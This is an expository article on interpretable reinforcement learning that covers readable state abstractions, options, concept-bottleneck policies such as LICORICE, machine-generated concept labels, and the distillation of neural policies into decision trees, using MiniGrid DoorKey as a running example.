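# Readable states and human-like high-level actions for agents that make sequences of decisions

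## What it means for a person to read an agent's states and actions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Many agents learn how to act by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. What they learn is usually stored in a neural network that takes images or other sensor data as input. Such an agent can perform very well even though nobody, including its designers, can tell how it interpreted its situation at a given moment or what it was in the middle of doing. Researchers in several lines of work therefore build agents so that a person can read the agent's state, which is the description of the situation that it acts on, and recognise the actions it chooses from.

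### One situation, described three ways

DoorKey is a small task from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for testing learning agents. Its official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives the agent's mission as "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent and the key start in one room, and the goal is in the other. The agent has seven primitive actions, the smallest the environment accepts: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door) and done. The task needs all of them except drop and done.

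A small version has a four-by-four grid, with squares labeled (column, row) starting from (1, 1) at the top left. The wall runs down the third column, with the door at (3, 2). The agent stands at (1, 2) and faces down. The key lies at (1, 4) and the goal at (4, 4).

The image of this state is a block of colour values in which a person sees a red triangle, a yellow key, a yellow door and a green square. The standard environment instead supplies a window of seven by seven tiles with three numbers for each tile, or 147 numbers. The three numbers encode the kind of object, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open (0), closed (1) or locked (2). A person with the code table could decode them tile by tile, but hardly fast enough to follow an agent as it acts.

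The same situation can also be described as a list of concepts, which are properties that a person can name and check. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024), a method for training agents that choose actions based on such concepts, uses twelve for DoorKey. Their values in this grid are: agent at column 1, row 2; agent facing down; key at column 1, row 4; door at column 3, row 2; door open, no; free to move right, yes; down, yes; left, no; up, yes. A person could also write a sentence, such as "The key is two squares ahead of the agent, and the door is shut."

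Each step towards ordinary language loses information. The twelve concepts omit the goal's position and don't distinguish a closed door from a locked one, which does no harm as long as the agent keeps the key. They also don't directly record that the agent is carrying the key. The reader has to infer this from the key's position, which becomes (0, 0) once the key has left the grid. The sentence leaves out more, so an agent that had only the sentence could reach the key but wouldn't then know which way to turn for the door.

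### States, actions and values

The usual formal model for a task of this kind is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action (Abel, 2020, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*).

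In plain DoorKey the transitions are nearly trivial, since "forward" moves the agent one square unless something blocks it. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) makes them less so by adding a probability of 0.05 that the key, once picked up, falls onto a neighbouring square. The environment pays nothing for failure and $1 - 0.9 \times (\text{steps taken} / \text{step limit})$ for success. With a limit of 500 steps, which the same paper sets for a grid of sixteen by sixteen, an agent that arrives after 50 steps earns 0.91 and one that arrives after 250 earns 0.55. (Strictly speaking, a reward like this makes the step count part of the state.)

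The model also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but often the agent sees only an observation, such as the tiles around it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, gives the example of a maze where one image of a door may fit many places, each of which may call for a different action. An agent that sees only observations must build its state from what it has seen so far, so the agent has partly constructed the "state" that a person would like to read.

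A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Two functions measure how good a policy is, here in the form that Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give them. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

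The action value is the same expectation when the agent first takes a particular action $a$ and follows the policy only afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi\right]$$

In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest value, assuming optimal play afterwards. The discount factor $\gamma$ keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it favours earning rewards sooner. One can also interpret $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to a horizon of about a hundred steps.

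Suppose we simplify the reward to 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and set $\gamma$ to 0.99. From the situation above, the agent needs thirteen primitive actions to reach the goal. The reward comes on the thirteenth step, so the state has a value of $0.99^{12}$, or about 0.89, which is also the action value of moving forward. If the agent first turns left, it wastes that step and another to turn back, so the action value of turning left is $0.99^{14}$, or about 0.87. The agent chooses between the two actions by comparing these values, but a person who reads them learns which action scores higher without learning anything about keys or doors.

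### Grouping states and bundling actions

A state abstraction $\phi$ is a function that assigns each detailed state in $S$ to one abstract state in a smaller set, $S_\phi$ (Abel, 2020, *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*). For DoorKey, $\phi$ might have four outputs: the key is on the floor and the door is shut; the agent has the key and the door is shut; the door is open; the agent is at the goal. In the small grid, the first output covers 28 detailed states, because the agent can stand on any of seven free squares and face any of four directions. Abel also gives the example of a hiker returning to a tent, who needs to track which side of a bridge they are on but not passing clouds or single footsteps.

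Not every abstraction is readable. The theory developed around efficiency. Abel asks that good abstractions be easy to discover, make learning efficient and still allow policies of high value (there are theorems on how much value a given abstraction can lose). These criteria do not require that a person be able to name the groups of states an abstraction forms. A function that groups states with similar action values may serve a learner very well and still produce groups that no language has a word for.

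An option is the formal version of a high-level action. Sutton, Precup and Singh define it as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start, $\pi$ is the policy it follows while it runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops on reaching state $s$. In their example of opening a door, the option may start where a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. A primitive action is also an option, one that always lasts one step. An agent can therefore use the same methods to choose between "turn left" and "open the door".

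The thirteen primitive actions of the DoorKey plan fall into three options. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* divides the task into the same three subtasks.

| High-level action | May start when | Primitive actions in this grid | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | the key is on the floor and the door is shut | forward, pick up | the agent has the key |
| Open the door | the agent has the key and the door is shut | left, forward, left, forward, right, toggle | the door is open |
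| Go to the goal | the door is open | forward, forward, right, forward, forward | the agent is at the goal |

The second and fourth columns use only the vocabulary of the abstract states, which is why state abstractions and options belong together. Suppose $\phi$ recorded whether the door was open but had no entry for the key. "Fetch the key" would then start and stop in the same abstract state, and a person following the log would have only the action's name to tell them what it had done. So a high-level action is readable only if the abstract state can express where the action starts and what is different when it stops. Readable states also need high-level actions, because with only primitive actions a person would have to read thirteen entries, ten of which leave the abstract state unchanged.

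Theorists also pair abstract states with abstract actions, for their own reasons. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) describes a common intuition in the field that abstract states are sets of detailed states and abstract actions are sequences of detailed actions. It argues that the hard part is deciding which sequence each abstract action stands for, which requires a suitable state abstraction. One way to tie the two together is the $\phi$-relative option, which starts in one abstract state and stops as soon as the agent leaves it. All three options in the table are $\phi$-relative. One can also start with the skills and derive the states from them, an approach Abel credits to George Konidaris.

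This arrangement limits what a person can read in two ways. First, the agent chooses "open the door" from the abstract state, but the option's own policy uses the detailed state to choose between left and forward. A person can therefore read the choice of option without knowing how the option works. Second, an abstract state does not record where inside its group the agent is, so two situations with the same description can turn out differently. "Open the door" takes six steps here but would take fewer if the agent had picked up the key beside the door. Cipollone and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the abstract model use the previous abstract state as well as the current one.

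### Readable as built, or explained afterwards

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to make an agent intelligible that the literature often conflates. It calls a model interpretable when the model itself is transparent. It uses "explainability" for justifying or clarifying a black box's decisions from outside the model, usually after training and with the help of a proxy.

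The agents that Ye and colleagues train are readable by design, at least in part. Their policy has the form $\pi(s) = f(g(s))$, where $g$ turns the image into the twelve concepts and $f$ chooses an action from those concepts alone. Ye and colleagues found cases in DoorKey where correcting one concept, whether the door is open, was enough to change the action. By contrast, if a second network were trained to write a commentary on a finished agent, editing the commentary to say that the door is open would not change the action, because the agent does not use the commentary to choose. The commentary may still be accurate, but somebody has to check that separately, since the agent can do its job well even when the commentary is wrong.

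Even so, "readable as built" rarely applies to a whole agent. In Ye and colleagues' design, $f$ is itself a neural network with two layers of 64 units, so a person can see what goes into the decision but not follow how the network weighs it. For this reason, Glanois and colleagues recommend judging the parts separately: the inputs, the model of how the world changes and what it rewards, and the decision rule. They also point out that the type of model does little to guarantee that a person can understand it. A decision tree can be too deep to work through by hand, and a simple rule is still hard to understand if its inputs are obscure. What counts as intelligible also depends on the reader, since an engineer and a legislator will want different things.

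### What "human-like" can mean for an action

The phrase "human-like actions" covers three properties, and an agent may have any of them without the others.

An action can have the name that people would give it. This is the easiest of the three to achieve. All of DoorKey's primitive actions have plain English names, but a log such as "left, forward, left, forward, right, toggle" is still tiresome to read.

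That log does not divide behaviour at the right grain. People divide behaviour into pieces whose size depends on their purpose. Sutton and colleagues describe a traveller who first decides whether to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, and eventually how to call a taxi, which involves dialling digits and, at a lower level, contracting muscles. An action at the right grain begins and ends where a person would say that one thing was over and another had begun. It does not need a name; a learning algorithm might come up with an option that only fetches the key and store it as "option 3".

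The remaining property is that the agent chooses its actions as a person would. An agent might have well-named actions of a sensible size and still choose them in ways no person would, for instance by opening and shutting a door several times before going through. Conversely, an agent trained to imitate people might make very ordinary choices through a policy that nobody can read. The agent's choices need to resemble a person's mostly so that people can predict its actions, not just recognise them when they happen. Named high-level actions provide at most the first two properties.

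### Why people want this, and where they disagree

If engineers can read an agent's policy, they can check before it is used whether it relies on meaningful relations or on accidental features of the training environment. Glanois and colleagues add that such systems are easier to debug and correct. During use, a person who sees that the agent has mistaken a shut door for an open one can correct that belief without any retraining. Readability also lets a supervisor judge a decision by its reasons before the results are known, which matters most in fields like medicine and finance, where a bad result may be irreversible. After an accident, a readable record of the agent's states and actions can help establish who was responsible.

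The main approaches differ in where the readable vocabulary comes from. In one, people choose the concepts in advance and the policy has to base its actions on them, as in Ye and colleagues' agents. Another describes the world as objects and relations, with statements such as On(cup, table), and writes the policy as rules over these. A third starts from the agent's skills and works out which distinctions between states the agent needs to plan with those skills. Others give the agent a set of named high-level actions. The last approach keeps the representation the agent has learned and translates it into human terms.

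People who hold these views disagree on three points. The first is how much readability limits an agent, since a vocabulary that suits people may omit something the task requires. The second is whether the labels are accurate. For example, a number labelled "door open" may have come to carry other information that the policy uses but the label doesn't describe. The third is whether readable states and actions help people predict and correct an agent, which they may not do even if the labels are accurate.

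## Policies that must act through concepts people have chosen

The most direct way to make an agent's state readable is to define its vocabulary first. People who know the task choose the properties that should matter, and the designers build the policy to choose actions using only those properties. The twelve DoorKey concepts are one such vocabulary.

Supporters of this approach note that people already explain machines' behaviour through concepts. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an expert who explains that "the robot encountered an obstacle and subsequently changed direction". A layer of concepts gives the expert a place to check whether the network detected the obstacle, or to enter one that it missed, which an ordinary neural network lacks. It also makes faults easier to locate.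 Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConceptTree* that when a robot picks the wrong skill, engineers find it hard to tell whether it misread the scene or applied faulty logic to a correct reading. With the concept values recorded, engineers can compare them with the scene and look for the fault in perception if the values are wrong, or in the decision rule if they are right. Training also ties each value to a meaning that people chose, so nobody has to work out afterwards what it stands for.

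### The policy and its loss

Researchers call a layer of predicted concepts through which all information must pass a concept bottleneck. Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for classification. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, describes a network that grades arthritis from knee scans. It first predicts such things as the spacing of the joint and the presence of bone spurs, then grades severity from those predictions alone. For an agent, the output is an action instead of a grade, which gives the same form as the DoorKey policy, $\pi(s) = f(g(s))$. The concept predictor $g$ and the action chooser $f$ can learn together by minimising a sum of two losses:

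$$L(\theta) = L^{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda L^{C}(\theta), \qquad L^{C}(\theta) = \sum_{j} \ell_j(c_j, \hat{c}_j)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the network's weights, and $L^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is whatever loss the reinforcement learning algorithm normally minimises to earn more reward. $L^{C}$ sums the errors between each predicted concept $\hat{c}_j$ and its label $c_j$. For a number, such as a distance, the error is usually the squared difference. For a category, it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that $g$ assigned to the correct answer. If the door is shut, that concept adds 0.11 to the loss when $g$ assigns "shut" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when the probability is 0.1.

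The weight $\lambda$ sets how much training prioritises accurate concepts relative to reward. At $\lambda = 0$, the bottleneck is an ordinary hidden layer, and its units can encode anything that helps earn reward, whatever concepts they are named after. A very large $\lambda$ favours accurate concepts even where that accuracy doesn't help with the task. Grupen used 0.1 for a cooking game.

### First uses, in teams of agents

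Grupen and colleagues presented policies of this kind in 2022. In the cooking game, several agents share a kitchen, where they have to fetch tomatoes, cook them and deliver the food. The team's reward isn't enough to determine which agents earned it or whether they cooperated, so the researchers used the concept layer to find out. They replaced one agent's estimates about its teammate with another value, in the simplest case zero, while the game ran. This kind of replacement is called an intervention. If the team's reward fell, the agent had been relying on its teammate; otherwise, the two had been working side by side without coordinating. Intervening on an agent's estimates about itself identified "lazy" agents, which the team could lose without any drop in reward.

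In the kitchen, coordinating agents depended heavily on which way the other one was facing. In a capture-the-flag game, interventions distinguished a defender from a teammate that had taken up attack. The defender did worse only when Grupen altered its estimates of the opposing attacker and of its own flag. One weakness of the method is that a zero may be a value that never appeared in the policy's training, so a fall in reward could come from the unfamiliar input and be weak evidence about coordination. Grupen examines this possibility and proposes ways to test it.

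Zabounidis and colleagues trained robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. Their concepts include whether an opponent is within tagging range, whether the attackers are coming from the left or the right, which opponent to chase, and the opponents' relative angles and distances. They doubted that an expert's list would always suffice, so they also designed a version with a residual channel, $r$, that carries other information from the observation around the concepts:

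$$\pi(s) = f(g(s), r(s))$$

The danger is that $r$ simply learns the concepts again and $f$ stops using $g$. To counter this, they "whiten" the combined outputs of $g$ and $r$ over each batch of training examples. If $X$ holds those outputs, $\mu$ is their mean, and $D$ and $\Lambda$ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, the whitened outputs are

$$X' = D \Lambda^{-1/2} D^{\top} (X - \mu)$$

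Full whitening removes all linear correlation between the outputs, but they can still depend on each other nonlinearly. Zabounidis and colleagues also often had to stop whitening after a few iterations because going further destabilised training, so the protection was incomplete.

The table gives the share of games that the defenders won. The version with a residual received only three of the five kinds of concept, leaving out angles and distances.

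| Setting | All concepts, no residual | Three concepts plus residual | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Real robots, with true concept values supplied | 0.95 | 0.00 | n/a |

The first two columns differ in vocabulary as well as in the residual, so they can't settle what the residual does. A further experiment comes closer. With the same three kinds of concept and no residual, the defenders won only 0.23 of the two-a-side games and 0.27 of the three-a-side games. The residual roughly doubled both figures, but a full vocabulary did better still. (These are averages over two training runs, and the runs with a residual varied a lot.)

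The last two rows show most clearly why the residual should be left out. All three policies were trained in simulation, and real robots move differently. The policy without concepts still won 35% of its games by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever its opponents did. The full-concept policy's win rate fell to 25%, but it rose to 95% when an algorithm replaced its concepts with the true values at every step. The same correction didn't help the policy with a residual, because nobody can correct the unnamed information in the residual. Each real-robot figure comes from only twenty games, but the difference is very large.

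Designers can also put the bottleneck in a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change, rather than in the policy. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) does this, and its model predicted the concepts with a mean accuracy of 91.9% on a collection of robot manipulation data.

### Why labels are scarcer here than in image classification

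The concept loss requires a label for every concept in every state it covers. For an image classifier, people can label a fixed set of pictures once. The tag-playing agents, however, learned over ten million time steps, and the simulator supplied the true concept values throughout. A camera on a real car or robot does not provide these values, and people could not label millions of states as an agent learns.

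Choosing a sample of states to label is hard because the states an agent visits change as its behaviour improves. An untrained DoorKey agent wanders about on the near side of the wall, so a sample from early in training contains hardly any open doors. Later, the agent regularly passes through the door and reaches states unlike those $g$ was trained on. In image classification, by contrast, the pictures stay the same however good the classifier gets.

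Successive states also share most of their concept values. In the small grid from the previous section, the agent's first move takes it from row 2 to row 3, next to the key. Only two of the twelve concept values change: the agent's row and whether it can move down. A person who labelled every state in order would spend most of their effort repeating the same answers.

### LICORICE, step by step

Ye and colleagues designed LICORICE to need few labels. It divides a fixed label budget equally over several rounds. For DoorKey they allowed 300 labels, 150 in each of two rounds. Each label gives the values of all twelve concepts in one state.

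Each round begins by running the current policy to collect unlabelled states. The algorithm keeps each state with probability 0.1, which reduces near-duplicates because states further apart in time tend to be less alike. It stops when it has ten times as many states as the round has labels. For DoorKey, this produces a pool of 1,500 states from about 15,000 steps.

The next step decides which 150 of the 1,500 deserve a label. The algorithm trains five separate concept networks on the labels gathered so far and compares their answers. For a concept with discrete values, the score of a state $s$ is

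$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} [\tilde{g}_i(s) = c]$$

where $N$ is the number of networks, $\tilde{g}_i(s)$ is the answer of network $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is $c$ and 0 otherwise. The score is thus the share of networks that disagree with the most common answer. If all five answer that the door is shut, $\alpha$ is 0; if three answer "shut" and two "open", it is 0.4. For continuous concepts the score is the variance of the five predictions. The algorithm requests labels for the twenty highest-scoring states, retrains the five networks with the new labels, and repeats this until it has used up the round's budget.

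It then trains the real concept predictor $g$ on all the labels so far, freezes it, and trains $f$ with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The improved policy collects the states for the next round. LICORICE therefore alternates between two losses instead of using the joint loss. Since $g$ stays fixed while $f$ learns from reward, the reward cannot change what a concept's value encodes. This removes one cause of leakage (extra information in a concept's value beyond what its name describes).

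In the two hardest tasks, $f$ tended to get stuck on what it had learned in early rounds. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a new $f$ at the end, with a penalty for differing from the previous policy. Without the penalty, the new policy might visit states where the labels are no longer relevant.

LICORICE was tested on five tasks with image input: balancing a pole on a cart, DoorKey, crossing a small grid among moving obstacles, and the Atari games Boxing and Pong. The table gives rewards as a share of the reward an agent gets when it learns from the true concept values. The "unlimited" baseline is Zabounidis and colleagues' joint training, adapted to a single agent. The simpler methods use the same budget as LICORICE, but either all at the start or at random moments.

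| Task | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, unlimited baseline | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, best simpler method | Reward, LICORICE with GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 36% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 89% | 83% |
| Moving obstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 96% | 22% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 98% | 13% |

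The unlimited baseline earned 97% to 100% on every task, so cutting labels by a factor of 2,000 or more barely reduced reward. Each label contains an answer for every concept, so 300 DoorKey labels are 3,600 separate answers, and 5,000 Pong labels, at seven concepts each, are 35,000. The labels were read from the tasks' source code or, for the Atari games, from the game's memory. They stand in for answers from a human annotator who makes almost no mistakes.

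Pong also shows that a high reward doesn't guarantee a readable state, so an agent's winning is a poor reason to trust the readout of its concepts. With 1,000 labels, the Pong agent earned 99% of the maximum reward while 65% of its concept values were wrong. With 5,000 labels, 24% were still wrong. Since a Pong concept can have hundreds of values and only an exact match counts as correct, many of these errors may be small and hardly matter for play.

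Ye and colleagues also removed each component in turn, and the one that mattered most depended on the task. Labelling in a single round cut the reward on the pole task from 100% to 53%. In DoorKey, keeping near-duplicates did the most harm, lowering the reward from 99% to 78%. In the grid with moving obstacles, dropping the disagreement score lowered the average to 58%, but runs varied so much that this figure is hard to interpret. In Boxing, no single component made much difference to reward.

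The intervention test corrupted the concept values in four of the tasks. Each discrete value changed at random with a probability of 0.2, and the continuous values received random noise. Reward dropped sharply, then rose again as the true values were restored one concept at a time, starting with the concept whose correction helped most. So $f$ responds to corrections, but the test doesn't show whether a person watching the agent would notice in time which value was wrong.

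### Can a machine supply the labels?

Ye and colleagues tried replacing the human annotator with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which is a large pre-trained model that takes images and text and answers in text. GPT-4o was usable in the two grid tasks but failed in the other three, with rewards under 25% of the maximum, as the last column of the table shows.

Errors on individual concepts explain much of this. On the pole task, GPT-4o estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well from four successive frames, but not their velocities. In Boxing, its estimates of the fighters' positions were off by more than five pixels about four times in five. It also made more errors in the grid tasks than one would expect from the rewards. In DoorKey, it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, the concept whose correction was enough to change the agent's action. Guessing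 would be wrong about 50% of the time. The trained agent inherited such mistakes, and its concepts were wrong 31% of the time in DoorKey, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. More labels from GPT-4o did not reliably help.

How accurate the labels need to be depends on the task. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) varied the accuracy of concept predictors and scored the resulting policies from 0 to 100. On a pole-balancing task, 85% accuracy capped the score at 43, while 95% allowed 77 with three concepts. In a MiniGrid task, 95% was enough for a score of 93, but in Pong and a simulation of insulin dosing it was not enough for good performance. Their Pong concepts are yes-or-no thresholds, so the 95% figure isn't comparable with Ye and colleagues' exact positions. They also prove that average accuracy offers no guarantee, because if the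 predictors make any errors at all, those errors can fall where they leave the agent unable to tell apart the two states whose action values differ most.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later work has used different models and questions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to label concepts in images automatically: score how closely an image matches the concept's name, run an object detector and apply a threshold, or ask a model whether the concept is present. Wen and colleagues used the third method for four kitchen tasks on a real robot, such as heating bread and brewing coffee. They asked GPT-5.1 for a yes or no on each concept in each recorded image. They then trained a small network to predict those answers, so that the robot could run without the large model. They also trained a decision tree to pick the next skill from the network's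 predictions.

Wen and colleagues measured the share of an episode's skill choices that the robot got right before its first error. With the previous step's concepts as additional input, the robot averaged 95% for putting away fruit and snacks, 85% for the bread task, 95% for fetching a cola and 37% for the coffee task. A vision-language model that picked the skills directly reached 43%, 68%, 20% and 5% on the same tasks, respectively. When they replaced GPT-5.1's answers with similarity scores from CLIP, an older model that rates how well a text fits an image, performance fell substantially on every task and the trees grew larger.

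This result is much better than GPT-4o's, but it is for an easier form of the problem. All the concepts are facts that a person could check in a single still image, such as whether the microwave door is open, and none is a velocity or a pixel position. The robot also learned from recordings of correct skill choices, so the states to be labelled did not shift as it improved. The two studies differ in model, question and task, so comparing them can't show how much of the gain comes from better models. Wen and colleagues warn that the labels may be unreliable for subtle visual states and complex spatial relations, and their robot did worst on the coffee task, which depends on subtle cues.

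Other researchers keep people involved but ask less of them. *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (2026) deals with yes-or-no questions about game footage whose answers serve as rewards. Motion doesn't show in a single frame, so the model receives sequences of five. People annotate a small reference set, which then serves to fit a correction for each question $j$ at time $t$:

$$a_j^{\mathrm{RAM}}(t) = \sum_{k} w_{k,j}\, a_k^{\mathrm{VLM}}(t) + b_j$$

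The corrected answer is a weighted mix of the model's answers to all the questions. This helps when the answers are related. For example, a confident "yes" to "is the agent holding the key?" is evidence that the key is not on the floor. In image classification, *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) likewise refines machine-made concept labels with a small number of human annotations.

In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from noisy labels. Their policy reconstructs the machine's concepts as a side task instead of acting through them, and its accuracy at this serves as an extra reward that steers exploration towards relevant objects. The robot arm succeeded in 80% of real-world trials. The method tolerates wrong labels well because it gives up the bottleneck, but this also removes the assurance that the action depends on the concepts a person can read.

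Machine labels are good enough to train a working robot when the concepts are yes-or-no facts visible in a still image. The case for at least some human labels remains strong for motion, exact positions and fine visual detail.

### Letting a language model propose what matters

So far, people have written the list of concepts, and a machine has at most filled in the values. Language models can also suggest which concepts to include. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) build a state abstraction from a user's request, such as "bring me a fruit". They first turn the image into a list of features in words, such as the objects in view and their colours. A language model then decides which features matter for the request. Finally, they convert these features back into an image, a mask with ones for the relevant objects and zeros everywhere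 else.

The policy learns by imitating demonstrations, and it receives only the mask. With $\phi(s, \ell)$ for the abstraction of state $s$ under request $\ell$, and $a$ for the demonstrator's action, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(\phi(s, \ell)) - a \rVert^2\right]$$

The language model turns each request into a mask, and the policy receives that mask instead of the request. A policy that has learned to fetch a tomato or an apple can therefore respond to "bring me a fruit", because the new words produce a mask similar to those it was trained on.

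In simulation, with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, Peng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices of relevant features with those of 18 people, who either typed out the features by hand or edited GPT-4's list. Editing the list took significantly less time than typing one out, and the resulting policies performed about as well. Both kinds of policy needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary imitation learning. The simulator supplied perfect object outlines and names, but on a real four-legged robot, which had to bring fruit and throw away drinks after one demonstration of each task, most failures came from wrong captions for the objects. The method also assumes that language can express whatever matters, which Peng and colleagues doubt for properties such as relative position.

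This gives a person less to read than a concept bottleneck does. The list shows which objects the policy can take into account, but the policy still works from pixels, and it has no value such as "door open: no" that a person could correct.

A short request can also leave out what the user cares about. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to throw away a can and steers around a laptop in the demonstration. Nothing in the request makes the laptop relevant, so the original method would mask it out. The new method looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in ways the request doesn't explain. It then uses the language model to suggest hidden preferences that might explain the difference and to estimate how probable each one is. If one stands out, such as "avoid electronics", the method adds it to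 the request and builds a new abstraction. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the robot asks the user.

Wen and colleagues apply the same idea to a true bottleneck. They give a language model the task, the robot's skills and an expert's sequence of actions, and it proposes concepts in fixed formats such as `microwave_door_open`. People review the candidates before any labelling begins. (Raman and colleagues automate a later step, choosing a small subset from a long list of candidates.) People still decide the vocabulary, but they approve a list instead of writing one, which saves work. A reviewer can easily remove a useless concept but will probably find it harder to notice a missing one, and an agent that must act through the list has no other way to learn about what is missing.

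## Objects, relations and rules: policies readable from input to action

A list of concepts shows what information an agent has, but not how it chooses an action. In Ye and colleagues' DoorKey agent, for instance, a neural network still maps the twelve concepts to an action.

Pong, a video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, shows why this can matter. Suppose an agent's concepts give the heights of the ball and both paddles, and these values are always correct. The agent may be moving its paddle to meet the ball, or it may be copying the opponent's paddle, which works just as well while the opponent keeps following the ball. The concept values look the same in both cases, although an agent that copies its opponent has not learned to play Pong.

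Interventions could tell the two apart, but each one tests a single change in a single state, and somebody has to think of it first. With a written rule, a reader can see which action the policy takes in every state the rule covers. Some researchers therefore replace the network with a decision tree, a set of logic rules or a short program, so that the step from concepts to action is readable too.

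### Trees, rules and programs

Each inner node of a decision tree compares one property of the state with a threshold, and the result determines which branch to follow. Each leaf at the end of a branch holds an action. With the three high-level actions from the first section, a tree for DoorKey needs only two comparisons. If the door is open, the agent goes to the goal. If the door is shut and the key's column is 0, which means the agent is carrying the key, it opens the door. Otherwise it fetches the key. This tree has five nodes, counting the leaves. A tree that chose between primitive actions would be much larger, because whether to turn or move forward depends on the agent's square and direction.

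Logic rules are built from predicates, which are true-or-false statements about objects. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this rule for DoorKey:

`pickup(X) :- key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X, Y)`

Under this rule, the agent should pick up X if X is a key and some door Y has the same colour. Since X and Y can stand for any objects, the rule still works in a grid with five keys. A tree over the twelve concepts would not, because those concepts can describe only one key. Trees are more convenient for measured quantities such as distances, since every node already compares a value with a number.

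Programs can also contain arithmetic, loops and named intermediate results. Designers often keep them short by restricting them to a small special-purpose language. Even such a language allows a great many programs, and *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) treats writing a program as its own reinforcement learning problem.

All three forms are readable only while they are short. The usual term for this is simulatability, meaning how easily a person can work out by hand what the policy will do in a given state.

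### Distilling a tree from a neural expert

A neural network learns through many tiny adjustments to its weights. A decision tree can't easily learn this way, because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on the agent's behaviour and occasionally has a large one. Engineers therefore commonly use distillation, in which they first train a network and then train a tree to copy its choices. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known distillation method for trees.

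VIPER works in rounds. In the first, the expert network plays, and the algorithm records each state with the expert's action, then fits a tree to these records. In later rounds, the tree plays instead. For every state the tree reaches, the algorithm looks up what the expert would have done, adds the state and that action to the records, and fits a new tree to all of them. The tree has to play because an imperfect copy drifts into states that the expert never visits, and the records must include the expert's actions for those states too. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

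An older method, DAGGER, already did this much. VIPER's addition is to concentrate on states where a mistake is costly. Before fitting each tree, it resamples the records so that a state $s$ appears in proportion to

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{*}(s, a)$$

where $V^{*}$ and $Q^{*}$ are the expert's state and action values. The weight is the gap between following the expert and taking the worst available action. In the DoorKey situation from the first section, the best action has a value of 0.886 and the worst, a needless turn, 0.869. The weight is therefore less than 0.02. Suppose the agent stood in front of lava instead, with the same best value, and a step forward would end the episode without reward. The weight would be 0.886, and that state would appear about fifty times as often in the training data.

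The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, with the ball and the agent's own paddle described by a few numbers, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459.

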